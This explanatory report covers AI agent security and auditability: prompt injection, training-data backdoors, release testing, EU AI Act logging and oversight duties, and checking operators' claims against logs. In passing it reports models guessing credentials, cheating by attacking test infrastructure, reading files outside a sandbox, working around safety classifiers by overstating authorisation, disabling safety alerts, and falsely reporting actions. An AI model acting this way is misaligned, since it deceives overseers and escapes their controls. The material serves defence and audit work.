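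In *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), OpenAI compares prompt injection against its browser agent to scams and social engineering, and considers a complete solution unlikely. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre gave a similar warning that month, because a language model has no built-in boundary between instructions and data. Training can make a model much better at telling the two apart, but it doesn't create that boundary. OpenAI's experience with GPT-Red fits this view, since longer training kept producing new attacks that broke existing models, and OpenAI then had to train newer models against them.

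### Planted behaviour and the protection of weights

An attacker may also try to change the model itself. Someone who can add material to the training data might teach the model to behave normally until it reads a certain phrase, and then to do something else. Ordinary tests would probably miss this, because the testers don't know the phrase. The main protections are to record where training data came from, restrict who can add to it, and search it for suspicious patterns.

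The same precautions apply to everything else that shapes the model, including the practice tasks developers use to train agents. Anthropic found that some computer-use tasks had accidentally rewarded Claude Mythos 5.1, the version of Fable 5.1 with fewer safeguards, for guessing credentials. The behaviour then spread to tasks outside the training set. Anthropic audited the whole collection and removed the faulty tasks from later training runs.

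Once training is finished, the developer has to protect the weights from theft and alteration. A thief could run the model privately, try attacks on it without limit, and then use the successful ones against every company that uses the same model. The thief could also train away the model's refusals. Encryption and access controls make theft harder. OpenAI lists encrypted checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) and stricter isolation among its protections for GPT-6 Astra. The company also paused a large training run and restarted it on August 28, once new safety and security requirements were in place.

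To protect a model against alteration, the developer signs a hash of the weights file. The signature check fails if an intruder has changed even one weight. But a valid signature shows only that the file is the one the developer released, so it doesn't rule out a behaviour that someone planted during training.

A company that runs an open-weight model on its own servers can perform this check. A company that rents access to a model does not have the model file, so it has to rely on the provider or on a proof of which model produced the response.

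### Testing before release

Release tests look for failures while the developer can still fix them or hold the model back. They cover failures that ordinary users run into by accident as well as deliberate attacks. The red team in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) imitates both attackers and ordinary users, and looks for harmful content as well as data theft.

OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking resources and complicated permissions. Every task had a safe solution, but Astra still made unauthorised transactions at a rate of 6.8%, compared with 38.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI gave Astra instructions on when to ask the user for confirmation, as it does by default for users, the rate fell to 4.3%. OpenAI deliberately made these tests difficult, so the rates in ordinary use should be lower. Still, the results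 show that a model can make a wrong payment even when nobody is attacking it.

Passing a test is weaker evidence than failing one. In another OpenAI test, the models faced very hard hacking puzzles and could cheat by attacking the test's own infrastructure. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated this way in 55.4% of runs and Astra in none. OpenAI cautions that this doesn't show that Astra would respect every boundary in real use.

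No browser attack succeeded against Fable 5.1 in testing, but with only 110 scenarios, that result is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true failure rate of up to about 2.7% of scenarios. This calculation assumes that the 110 are a random sample of what the agent will meet, which is optimistic because the attackers had developed their attacks against an older model.

Anthropic is fairly open about what its own tests miss. Its automated behaviour audit includes few scenarios with several agents and few very long tasks. Outside evaluators, rather than its own tests, caught several recent incidents. In one, a partner noticed Fable 5.1 reading files outside its sandbox, the restricted area it was supposed to work in, and then found that the previous model, Fable 5, had used the same exploit. Anthropic also found signs that its model sometimes recognises a test without saying so, in which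 case it may behave differently than it would at work.

Tests can also contain mistakes. For earlier system cards, Gray Swan labelled some runs "without thinking" although the models were reasoning before they answered. It has since corrected the error, but a company that chose its settings based on those figures could have been misled.

### Harms that leave no structural sign

Model security has some benefits that a monitor checking actions cannot provide. A more robust model attempts fewer bad actions, so the monitor has fewer to catch. A blocked call can also leave the agent stuck, whereas a model that ignores an injected instruction continues with its original task.

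Training can also prevent harms that depend on meaning. Anthropic had a version of Mythos 5.1 with reduced safety training run a simulated social media campaign to discourage people from voting, and it scored a median of 29.5 out of 32 on the task. The ordinary version refused. In a trace, the campaign would look like legitimate marketing, because both involve creating accounts, writing posts and checking how many people had read them. The structural rules that Kekatos and colleagues tested on R-Judge missed most of the unsafe records for much the same reason.

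A model can also refuse only the harmful part of a request. When Mythos 5.1 was asked to write a novel scene in which someone makes a deceptive phone call about polling places, it worked on the scene but left out the script of the call, because the script would work equally well outside the novel. No rule about the order of tool calls could separate the scene from the script. Another language model could try, but it would have to make the same judgment.

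These refusals aren't reliable enough to be the only protection. Without additional safeguards, Mythos 5.1 refused 90.3% of malicious coding requests and about 86% of malicious computer-use tasks. It also completed 98.4% of the permitted but sensitive coding requests, so it wasn't refusing everything that sounded dangerous.

### Why a robust model still needs a record and a rule

A system card gives the share of test attacks that succeeded. An auditor can't tell from that figure whether an injection caused a particular payment, and needs the trace to find out.

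An auditor still needs a record from the approval system, because a model's good behaviour isn't evidence that its actions were authorised. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 accepts claims of authorisation that it can't verify more readily than Opus 5 does. When Anthropic monitored its own staff's use, it also found that Fable 5.1 worked around safety classifiers in fewer than 0.01% of completions, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised.

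The model may also behave correctly but act on a permission that was granted by mistake. Suppose an administrator mistakenly sets up the payment agent to let any employee approve a new payee. Maria adds her cousin's firm, approves it herself and asks the agent to pay its invoice. The model has no injected instruction to resist, the request looks like ordinary work, and the system confirms that Maria may approve the payee. The company can catch this payment only if it has a rule that the requester and the approver must be different people, and checks the payment against that rule.

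## Written policies and the path from text to check

If the company has no written rule requiring the requester and the approver to be different people, Maria's payment to her cousin's firm doesn't break a rule, and a monitor has no criterion to apply, however good the log is. An engineer could add the check without asking anyone, but would then be deciding how the company controls its money. A written policy gives the rule an owner who has to answer for it. It also gives the rule a version number, so an auditor can find out months later what the rule was on the day of the payment.

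Written policies also settle matters that a monitor can't, such as who responds to an alarm and who may switch the agent back on. But a sentence in a policy has no effect on an agent's payments until someone turns it into a check that a program can run, and its meaning can change in the process.

### What each document can bind

| Document | Whom it binds | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| Law, such as the EU's AI Act | Companies that supply or use the agent | Public authorities and courts |
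| Technical standard | Nobody, unless a law or contract gives it force | The company, or an outside assessor |
| Company policy | Employees, and the agent where a program enforces it | Managers and auditors |
| Model documentation | Nobody by itself, since it describes a model | Anyone able to test the model |
| Published behaviour rules | The developer, as a public commitment | Mostly the developer |

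Published behaviour rules, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, describe how a developer's models should act. They cover every customer's agent, so they can't contain one company's rule about whom its agent may pay.

Model documentation leaves out much of what determines how an agent behaves. Otsuka and colleagues call model cards "descriptive and non-binding", and say that an agent's identity lies largely in its configuration, which includes its standing instructions, tools and credentials. A model card remains accurate even after someone steals the agent's credentials, because the theft doesn't change the model.

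The law binds companies, but it often doesn't settle who pays when an agent causes harm. As of April 2026, Otsuka and colleagues knew of no jurisdiction with a liability framework for autonomous agents. Until such a framework exists, a company and its vendor would do well to divide liability in their contract.

### When European law treats an agent as high-risk

The AI Act's specific duties on logging, documentation and human oversight apply only to high-risk AI systems. The Act has no separate category for agents, but according to the law firm Steptoe, the European Commission has confirmed that the existing definitions of "AI system" and "general-purpose AI model" cover them. In *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, the Commission describes an agent as something that processes input from its environment and acts on it, for example by issuing function calls.

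An agent is high-risk if it is a product covered by the laws in Annex I, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an outside assessment. An agent can also be high-risk if it has one of the uses listed in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III*, in areas such as biometrics, employment and law enforcement.

Paying suppliers isn't one of the listed uses, so the invoice agent is probably not high-risk. An agent that ranks job applicants is almost certainly high-risk. The European Commission gives the example of a system that evaluates candidates and affects which ones employers see. Both agents could run on the same model and harness.

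Whether a system counts as high-risk depends on the purpose that the provider, the company that puts it on the market, states in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat high-risk uses as intended if a provider presents its agent as suitable for all kinds of work and doesn't consistently exclude those uses, particularly where they are feasible and foreseeable. For example, a provider can't rely on terms of service that exclude recruitment if its advertisements show the agent screening applicants.

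Under the Act, a customer also takes on a provider's duties if it changes an agent's intended purpose so that the agent becomes high-risk, or if it substantially modifies or puts its own name on an agent that is already high-risk. For example, a company that bought an agent to pay invoices and then set it to screen applicants would meet the first condition.

The law firm Arthur Cox notes that, under the draft, human involvement doesn't affect whether a system is classified as high-risk, because human oversight is one of the duties that high-risk status brings. The Act exempts some Annex III systems that pose no significant risk and don't significantly influence decisions. But according to another law firm, PLMJ, the draft denies this exemption to a component of an interconnected system, such as one based on agents, though it leaves room for functions that are genuinely separable. A vendor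 therefore can't avoid high-risk status for a recruiting agent by splitting it into small tools and claiming the exemption for each.

These guidelines are still a draft, and the final version won't be binding either. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

### Logs, documentation and oversight under the AI Act

*Article 12* of the Act, in the European Commission's online edition, requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The log must capture events that help identify risks and substantial modifications, support the provider's monitoring after sale, and let the deployer (the organisation using the system) monitor its operation.

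Article 12 prescribes minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, which recognises people at a distance. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. The provider of a recruiting agent has to work out which events are relevant. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* objects that Article 12 doesn't establish which records would settle a given claim. The article also doesn't mention tamper protection or records from a second writer. A provider could plausibly satisfy it with a log that only the harness writes. That arrangement let Dai and colleagues falsify aider's records without breaking the hash chain.

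Providers must keep the logs for at least six months, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, and *Article 26* in the Commission's edition sets the same minimum for deployers. Both duties cover only logs that the provider or deployer controls. If an agent runs on a vendor's servers, the deployer may control little of its log, so it should settle access to the log in the contract. The period must also suit the system's purpose, and other laws, especially data protection laws, can change it. Banks and other financial institutions keep these logs among the records that financial law already requires.

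The provider must keep its technical documentation for much longer, ten years according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 18*. If a rejected applicant complains after eight months, the provider will still have a description of how the agent was supposed to log its decisions, but may have lawfully deleted the log. A company that expects disputes should base its log retention period on how long people have to bring them.

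*Article 11* requires the provider to write the technical documentation before putting the system on the market, and to keep it up to date. Small and medium-sized companies may use a simplified form. The required contents, in *Annex IV*, go well beyond a model card. They include:

- the intended purpose and the software versions;
- how the system interacts with other software, including other AI systems;
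- the architecture, and how its components work together;
- the human oversight measures and the cybersecurity measures;
- test logs and reports, with dates and the signatures of those responsible;
- changes made over the system's life, and the plan for monitoring it after sale.

An agent's interactions with other software include its use of tools, so an accurate document would help an auditor list the paths an action can take. The miscount in *Governed MCP* suggests that a provider could get that list wrong in good faith.

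Under Article 14, people must be able to oversee the system effectively while it is in use. The provider must enable them to understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, and interpret, override or reverse its output. They must also be able to halt the system in a safe state with a "stop" button or something similar, and to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The oversight measures must match the system's risks and autonomy.

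Most of Article 14's wording suits a system that recommends something to a person, who then decides. An agent may already have sent rejection letters when its overseer notices a problem, and neither a stop button nor a right to reverse the output can unsend them. Oversight of such an agent arguably has to include a decision point before irreversible actions. Article 14 doesn't specify one, and it requires separate confirmation by two people only for biometric identification.

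Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and must monitor the system. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities. After a serious incident, it must inform the provider immediately. A deployer can't meet these duties without some form of runtime monitoring, even if that is a person reading logs.

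### Dates and enforcement

None of these duties on high-risk systems applies yet. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which the European Parliament and Council adopted in July 2026, postponed them. It moved the start date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I. According to the regulation, the dates moved because technical standards were late and member states were slow to set up authorities.

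The Act will apply to systems already on the market by the relevant date only if their design changes significantly afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Developers often put a new model into an existing agent, so whether the Act applies to that agent will often depend on whether authorities treat a change of model as a significant change in design.

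Which authority enforces the rules depends on who built the agent and its model. When the same company or corporate group develops both the agent and its general-purpose model, the Commission's AI Office has exclusive responsibility, with some exceptions. National authorities oversee agents that software firms build on another company's model, as well as most companies that only use agents. The AI Office can demand information, inspect premises and impose fines. To force a company to cooperate, it can also impose periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover for each day.

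The regulation leaves most checking before sale to the provider, which decides whether its own system is high-risk, under the supervision of the authorities. Outside assessors mainly deal with Annex I products, and the regulation's list of their areas of competence includes only biometric systems from Annex III. The list also has a code for "emerging AI technologies", which expressly includes agentic AI, so an assessor can apply for designation in that field.

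### Standards that are still drafts

A provider can show compliance more easily by following a harmonised standard. The *Frequently Asked Questions* from the Bundesnetzagentur, Germany's network regulator, explain that a standard counts as harmonised once the EU has published it in its Official Journal. Authorities then presume that a system following the standard meets the requirements that the standard covers. This presumption doesn't apply to draft standards.

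For logging, the relevant projects are ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on logging by AI systems, and prEN 18229-1, a European one on logging, transparency and human oversight. The "pr" marks a draft. *Auditable Claims* describes guidance on logging as still in preparation in autumn 2026, and compares four other documents that bear on agents:

| Document | Status in September 2026 | Subject |
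|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 300-1 | Initial public draft | Documentation of datasets and models |
| NIST AI 200-2 | Initial public draft | Evaluation of AI |
| AIMS, from the IETF | Working-group draft | Identity and authorization of agents |
| OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications | 2026 edition | Ten security risks, with mitigations |

NIST is the US standards agency, the IETF develops the internet's technical standards, and OWASP is a software security non-profit. None of the four creates a legal duty. The word "MUST" in AIMS sets a condition for software that claims to implement the draft.

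NIST AI 300-1 leaves whole systems "to future work", so a company could follow it and document nothing about its agent's approval gate, tools or gateway rules. Yue Zhao, first author of *Auditable Claims*, proposed to NIST that developers document the versions of an agent's tool descriptions together with the model. This would help because changing a tool can alter what an agent does as much as changing the model.

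AIMS was an individual submission with unfinished security sections when Otsuka and colleagues examined it in April, and the IETF's working group has since adopted it. It requires tamper-evident audit records and lists seven minimum fields for them. One field is the action requested, but the list omits the arguments that determine the action's effect, such as the recipient. A checker could not tell from a log with only those seven fields whether an agent had followed the payee rule. OWASP's list recommends logging such arguments, and a company that follows AIMS should add them.

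### One sentence of policy as a checkable rule

*Auditable Claims* works through an invented firm whose agent emails documents to people outside it. The firm states that "a person approves every external email". This sounds precise enough for a brochure, but a programmer can't implement it without making several decisions. The paper's replacement, policy P-7, makes them as follows:

| What the sentence leaves open | P-7's answer |
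|---|---|
| Who counts as "a person"? | Someone signed in; permissions that an agent obtains for itself don't count |
| What counts as approving? | A grant from the authorization server |
| When must the approval come? | Before sending |
| What does the approval cover? | One recipient and the hash of each attachment |
| Does "every" email need its own decision? | No, one grant can list several documents for the same recipient |
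| What is "external"? | Any address outside the firm's email domain |
| Which emails count? | Only those with an attachment |

Some of these answers make the rule stricter than a reader might expect. Under P-7, clicking "confirm" in the agent's chat window doesn't count as approval. AIMS also states that such confirmations "do not by themselves constitute authorization". Because the grant is tied to a hash, the agent needs a new grant if it corrects a typo in a document after approval.

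Other answers make the rule much weaker. An agent that pastes a confidential contract into the body of an email, with no attachment, complies with P-7. If the firm enforces P-7 but still advertises the original sentence, it promises more than it checks.

In the temporal logic that expresses the payee rule, the core of P-7 is

□ ∀r, h. (send(r, h) ∧ external(r) → ◆ grant(r, h)).

Here send(r, h) means the agent sends recipient r a file with hash h, and grant(r, h) means a signed-in person has approved that file for that recipient. The formula leaves out the expiry of grants. If grants last an hour, the operator ◆ needs a one-hour limit.

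P-7 still leaves some choices to whoever writes the code that produces these events. They must decide whether an internal mailing list that forwards messages to outside addresses counts as an outside recipient, and whether a copied recipient counts as a recipient. The policy's owner should make these choices, because the choices determine which emails leave the firm without approval.

The rule for Maria's payment involves a similar trap. A programmer might compare the person who requested a payment with the person who approved that payment. But Maria approved the payee, and the payment itself needed no approval after that. A rule that catches her has to connect the two events:

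□ ∀p, u. (pay(p, u) → ◆ ∃v. (approve(p, v) ∧ v ≠ u)),

where pay(p, u) is a payment to p that u requested, and approve(p, v) is v's approval of p as a payee. In words, somebody other than the requester must have approved the payee at some point. The rule would still miss Maria if she had two user accounts, or if she persuaded a colleague to make the request, so the company also needs a procedure for issuing accounts.

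### Translation by a language model

A large company may have hundreds of policy sentences, and a language model is a natural choice for translating them. Dantas and colleagues consider this translation step the bottleneck in making agents safe. They cite a benchmark in which models translated descriptions of planning problems into PDDL, a formal language for stating a starting situation, the possible actions and a goal. Depending on the model, only 24.8% to 34.2% of the translations had the right meaning. GPT-4o had the lowest share, although 96.1% of its output was valid in form, and the best model with special training for the task had the highest.

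These percentages are out of date, because GPT-4o dates from 2024 and models have become much better at formal reasoning since then. The benchmark also tested planning problems rather than company policies, so the figures wouldn't transfer directly even for the same model. The gap between correct form and correct meaning is the more lasting finding, because a program that checks a formula's grammar can't detect a wrong meaning. Dantas and colleagues trace false assurance to this gap, since a monitor can enforce the wrong rule perfectly.

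Suppose a model translated P-7 but required only that the recipient appear in some earlier grant, without matching the file. The formula would be valid, and it would work on ordinary traffic. The policy's owner could find the error without reading any logic, by deciding what should happen in a few short example runs:

| Example run | P-7 | Translation without the file |
|---|---|---|
| Kim's grant covers file A; the agent sends Kim file A | Complies | Complies |
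| The agent sends Kim file A; the grant comes a minute later | Violates | Violates |
| Kim's grant covers file A; the agent sends Kim file B | Violates | Complies |
| The agent pastes file A into an email without an attachment | Complies | Complies |

The third run shows that the translation is wrong. The fourth shows a weakness in the policy itself, since the owner probably wouldn't want that email to go out. A few examples let the person who understands the policy check a formula written by another person or a program, though they can't prove the translation correct.

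A better model won't remove the need for the owner. Unlike the planning problems in a benchmark, which have known correct translations, "A person approves every external email" can't be translated correctly until the firm decides whether a batch approval counts. A capable model could list such open questions, which would be very useful, but if it answers them without telling the firm, it has set the firm's policy.

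### Policies that a program can read

A company can write its policy in a form that a program enforces directly, such as AgentSpec's triggers and conditions or Progent's lists of permitted tools and arguments, rather than translating prose afterwards. The official text is then also the enforced text, so the two can't diverge. Fewer people can read such a policy, though, and a finance manager who can't read it can't really approve it. A reasonable compromise is to keep the prose sentence, the formal rule and the example runs together under one version number. If the log records that number with each verdict, as Agent Flight Recorder does, an auditor can also find the prose that applied.

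Some rule files are only standing instructions to the model. Otsuka and colleagues mention one, OpenClaw's SOUL.md, which describes the agent's lasting values and goals. A company that writes its payee rule there hasn't enforced the rule, because the model may not follow it.

Permissions are the most widely used machine-readable policies. OAuth, the common standard for granting software access to an account, attaches a scope to each token, such as permission to read email. Otsuka and colleagues point out that OAuth has no way to map these scopes to what an agent can do. They also describe a rule that the permissions an agent delegates must be a subset of its own, which a program can easily check. If the invoice agent may make payments of up to $5,000 and asks a second agent to handle foreign suppliers, the second agent's limit cannot exceed $5,000. No deployed standard yet verifies this over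 a chain of several agents.

AIMS calls for policies that are "versioned, reviewable", but leaves their language and content to each deployment. This is sensible, since a general standard couldn't cover every company's rules. But two companies that both implement AIMS can then have policies that no common tool can compare.

### Whether practice follows the documents

Having a document is much easier than doing what it describes. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that teams tend to point to an organisation chart and assume it is enough to show human oversight under Article 26. The IAPP would accept as evidence a named reviewer with the authority to decide, a trigger for stepping in, an escalation route, and a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally. This is a practitioner's observation and not a survey, but the test is a good one. For the invoice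 agent, it would mean checking the approval log to see whether the finance manager ever refused a payment, since an organisation chart shows only that she holds the job.

The credentials an agent uses can also make a policy unenforceable. According to a figure Otsuka and colleagues cite, only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as having their own identities. The others run them on shared keys or employees' credentials. If a policy states that "the invoice agent may not add payees" but the agent uses Maria's credentials, the accounting system can't distinguish its actions from hers, so nobody can enforce or audit the rule there.

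Specific claims have also failed when someone checked them, including claims about Microsoft's audit log for Copilot and about some of the services that offered Llama models. The Copilot fault does not show how often other products' logs are wrong, and the Llama audit concerned models rather than agents. But in both cases the documentation looked the same before and after the discovery, and people found the discrepancy only by comparing the documentation with what the system did.

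## Testing an operator's claim against the records

To check whether an agent's behaviour matches its operator's documents, an auditor has to know which records would reveal a difference. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, by Yue Zhao and colleagues, presents a method for this. In its example, a firm's agent emails documents to outsiders under policy P-7, and the firm states that "a person approves every external email". This claim covers every external email the agent sends, including any missing from its log.

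### Fixing the claim before reading the records

Zhao and colleagues call a claim auditable only if it specifies four things and the auditor can obtain the records it names. For the firm's emails in March 2026, the four are:

| Element | The March claim |
|---|---|
| Policy and version | P-7, version 3 |
| Actions and period | Emails with an attachment that the agent sent to external addresses from 1 to 31 March |
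| Records and their writers | The agent's own log; the authorization server's log of grants; the mail gateway's log of deliveries |
| Decision rule | Every such email needs a grant, approved by a person before sending, that names its recipient and attachment |

"Our agent is safe" specifies none of these, so no record could prove or disprove it. The firm also has to specify all four before anyone reaches a verdict. Otherwise it could find a bad email in the logs from the first week of March and then limit its claim to the other three weeks.

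The definition draws on financial auditing, where an auditor accepts an engagement only if there are suitable criteria and obtainable evidence. Zhao and colleagues leave out two other parts of that practice, sampling and materiality (how large an error must be to matter), which makes their test very strict. A financial auditor can check a sample of payments and disregard a trivial mistake, but under their test a single email would disprove the March claim.

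### Supported, contradicted or undecidable

The decision rule leads to one of three verdicts:

- Contradicted, if the records establish that at least one email covered by the claim broke the policy.
- Supported, if the records establish that they include every email covered by the claim, and each one complied.
- Undecidable, in all other cases. The auditor then names the missing record.

Some violations consist of something missing, such as a grant. An auditor can call a missing grant a violation only if the grant log is complete for the relevant period. Otherwise, the grant may have existed and its log entry may have been lost.

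"Undecidable" differs from the "inconclusive" verdict of a monitor on a running agent. A monitor is often inconclusive because the run isn't over, so waiting may help, but waiting can't recover a lost log. Garg, Jia and Datta (2011), in *A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs*, handled both situations with one algorithm. It treats each basic statement about the log as true, false or unknown, checks as much of the policy as it can, and returns the rest for someone to check when more information arrives. They estimated that a program could fully settle 17 of the 84 clauses on disclosing information in HIPAA, the American health-privacy law. Other clauses depend on matters a person has to judge, such as whether a hospital believed a death was suspicious.

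### One claim, five states of evidence

Zhao and colleagues constructed the records in their example for teaching, and no agent actually ran.

At first the auditor has only the agent's configuration. It includes an approval step and lets the agent email any address, although the task involves only one outside lawyer. The configuration shows what the agent was able to do, but it contains no emails, so the auditor can't determine from it whether the March claim is true.

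The other four states each add an email:

| Email | Agent's log | Authorization server's log | Gateway's log | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tx-19 | Names a grant | The user Alvarez approved that grant for this recipient and file | Delivery of the same file to the same recipient | Complied |
| tx-23 | A confirmation in the chat window, but no grant | Complete, with no matching grant | Delivery to a press address | Violated P-7 |
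| tx-31 | No grant, and no identifier linking the entry to other records | Lost for that hour | Delivery | Undecidable |
| Fourth email | No entry | No matching grant | Delivery from the agent's account | Undecidable |

For tx-19, the server recorded the approval three seconds before the agent sent the email, and the gateway logged the delivery a second later. Three systems wrote these entries separately, and the hashes of the attachment match. This is good evidence about one email, but it doesn't cover the rest of the month.

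For the email tx-23, the agent's own interface recorded that someone using Alvarez's account had clicked "confirm". But P-7 requires a grant from the authorization server, which had issued none, so this email alone contradicts the March claim. Alvarez may well have read the email and wanted to send it. If so, the firm's public sentence would be true of tx-23 in the everyday sense, even though the auditable version is false.

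A firm can avoid this outcome by turning confirmations into grants. The July draft of AIMS, the proposed standard for agent identity, describes one way to do so (Kasselman, 2026). The authorization server sends a notification to the user's phone, where the user approves or denies the request outside the agent's software. The draft adds that this may need further design work, because the underlying protocol isn't well suited to confirmations in the middle of a task.

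For tx-31, the firm lost the server's log for that hour while moving its storage. The auditor would be wrong to call the email a violation, because the missing entry may have recorded a valid grant. The auditor reports the loss separately as a record-keeping failure. If the lost hour fell within the period when someone could have issued a grant for tx-23, the server's log would also be incomplete for that email, and the contradiction would disappear.

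The fourth email appears only in the gateway's records, although the agent's log is signed and its hash chain passes verification. The agent may have sent the email by a route that its log doesn't cover, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account. The gateway recorded only the account, so the auditor can't tell which of these happened.

Only the agent's own log entry links tx-23 to the agent. If the log had omitted it, the auditor would have had another unexplained delivery from a shared account, like the fourth email, and the verdict would have been "undecidable" instead of "contradicted". An operator can therefore benefit from keeping a worse log. To fix this, Zhao and colleagues suggest that the gateway record which program sent each email. Until it does, a buyer would be wise to treat "undecidable" as a reason not to rely on the claim.

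### Why identical records can't settle a claim

The theory behind these verdicts rests on one short argument. A decision rule is sound if it returns "supported" only when the claim is true and "contradicted" only when it is false. Suppose an auditor has only the agent's log, which lists emails a and b, both with valid grants. Two histories fit this log. In one, the agent sent only a and b. In the other, it also sent c without a grant and left it out of the log. Then:

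1. The rule reads the same log in both histories, so it must return the same verdict.
2. "Supported" would be wrong in the history that includes c.
3. "Contradicted" would be wrong in the history without c.
4. A sound rule can therefore only return "undecidable".

Ferrando's condition for a monitor with enough information has the same form, but here it applies to a claim about many actions. Zhu and Chang (2026), in *ClaimReceipt*, use it for claims about experiments in which AI agents trade as buyers and sellers. They checked which kinds of record would determine twelve claims, such as the seller's profit on a deal or whether two arms of an experiment differed only as intended. Neither a transcript with the outcome nor a generic signed receipt determined any of them, because each omitted something that every claim depended on. A receipt that also opened the private data behind a transaction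 determined six. Their full set of records determined all twelve, as they had designed it to.

Even a perfect log isn't enough to prove some claims. *On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies* (2011) describes a doctor who is allowed to send patients' records to his own practice only for treatment, and it models what a doctor interested only in treatment would do. If the hospital's X-ray was already good enough for a diagnosis, such a doctor wouldn't send it, so a log showing that he did reveals a violation. If the X-ray wasn't good enough, he might have sent it for treatment or for profit, and the log would be the same. The log can therefore refute his claim that he acted only for treatment, but in practice it can't prove it. An operator's claim that its agent uses client data "only to serve the client" has the same problem.

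### Three conditions for support

Zhao and colleagues derive three conditions from this argument. They prove each one by starting with a history in which the claim is true and constructing another in which it is false, without changing the records the auditor can rely on.

The auditor needs an independent record that covers every email the agent sends. If the only log is the agent's, the agent could have sent a violating email and left it out. A gateway that logs every delivery would have a record of that email. The auditor should check that every email in either log also appears in the other, as Dai and colleagues did with their ledger.

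The record must also tie each approval to the action's arguments. Suppose the authorization server records that Alvarez approved "an email" at 10:02, but doesn't record which attachment she approved. The entry would be the same whether she approved the file the agent sent or a different one. P-7 avoids this problem because its grants include the file's hash. The batch approvals that P-7 allows may also be safer than requiring approval before every email, since people who approve requests all day tend to stop reading them.

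An intact log can still be incomplete. If an agent sends an email but leaves it out of the log before signing, the signatures, the hash chain and any outside checkpoint of them are the same as if the email had never been sent, so they pass verification either way.

Refuting a claim takes much less evidence than supporting it. Suppose an operator claims that every email its agent sent with an attachment in March had a grant, and the agent sent 400 such emails. One email is enough to refute the claim if it is certainly the agent's and a complete grant log contains no grant for it. To support the claim, the auditor has to match all 400 emails to grants and also show that the agent sent no others. A firm that can match 399 but has lost the record of one would do better to say so than to claim "every".

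### If the independent writer isn't honest

The theory assumes that the gateway and the authorization server are outside the audited party's control and accurately record what passes through them. In the example, other teams at the same firm run both systems and export their logs. Those teams may be independent of the team that runs the agent, but a client who distrusts the whole firm has little reason to trust them more than the agent's team.

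Financial auditors face this problem too. Under PCAOB's *AS 2310* (2023), a standard from the American audit regulator, an auditor who wants a bank to confirm a balance should send the request directly to the bank and obtain the reply directly from it. The auditor should not use an intermediary if the company being audited could override the intermediary's safeguards against altered messages. Kahn (2020), in *If Ernst & Young auditors had done this one thing*, describes two cases in which auditors did not get direct confirmation. The Italian company Parmalat had its auditors send a confirmation request to an address that belonged to one of its own lawyers. At Wirecard, a German payments company, the Financial Times reported that auditors relied for three years on screenshots and documents supplied by Wirecard and a trustee. The bank in question later said that neither had ever held an escrow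 account there.

An outside auditor checking the email claim should therefore read the delivery log on the gateway itself, preferably a gateway run by another company, rather than accept a file from the firm's IT department.

Faults in the independent writer, whether accidental or dishonest, can undermine the audit in different ways. If the gateway can omit deliveries, a fully matched log no longer rules out further emails, and the auditor can't support the claim. If the authorization server can omit grants, a missing grant no longer proves a violation, so tx-23 doesn't contradict the claim. If someone can add grants afterwards, an unapproved email may appear to comply, and the auditor may support a false claim.

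The theory also assumes that an approval from a signed-in account came from the account's holder. This fails if a colleague uses the holder's unlocked computer, or if the agent can act through the account. *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) adds that someone must separately verify the approver's role and authority, and that even a valid approval doesn't show that the approver understood the consequences.

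The agent must also be unable to alter the independent systems. TechSpot's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled safety guardrails* (2026) reports OpenAI's disclosure that one of its agents disabled automatic alerts, so this is a practical concern. An agent with administrative access to the mail gateway could damage the record meant to check it, even if every employee were honest.

### If the audited party invents actions

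Zhao and colleagues assume that the audited party, meaning the agent and the team that runs it, may omit actions from its records but never records an action it didn't take. Their theory does allow for records of approvals that nobody gave.

This assumption is optimistic, because agents do report actions they never took. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 20,574 coding sessions in which inaccurate self-reports made up 22.58% of the misaligned episodes. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) explains how this can happen. In 469 runs, a proprietary model gave a wrong answer and no tool call was executed. In 462 of these, the model had written a tool call and a final answer in the same reply. The harness accepted the final answer and ended the run before executing the call, so the answer stated the result the model predicted.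 The models tested included old ones such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and the harness was partly at fault. If a harness logs only the calls it executes, invented reports like these do not enter the action log.

People falsify records too. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) cites a survey of 100 practitioners, some of whom described colleagues doing so. Automatic checks on a record's form offer little protection, because a false record that is properly filled in passes them all. When Brandes tested a format for recording decisions, its validator rejected records with a required field missing but accepted one whose claim, rule and scope were all empty.

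The three conditions still hold if the audited party can invent records as well as omit them. It then has more ways to produce the same records, so any two histories that prevented a verdict before still do. The contradiction is less certain, because if the agent's log could contain invented entries, its entry for tx-23 wouldn't prove that the agent sent the email. A person using the shared account might have sent it instead. An operator has little reason to invent a violation, but a confused agent might. The gateway's record of the sending program would also settle whether the agent or a person sent the email.

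Invented entries in the records matter more when an operator claims that an agent always does something, such as "the agent checks every new supplier against the sanctions list", because they make the operator look compliant. To support that claim, the auditor would need the list provider's own record of the searches.

### Meeting the conditions is not enough

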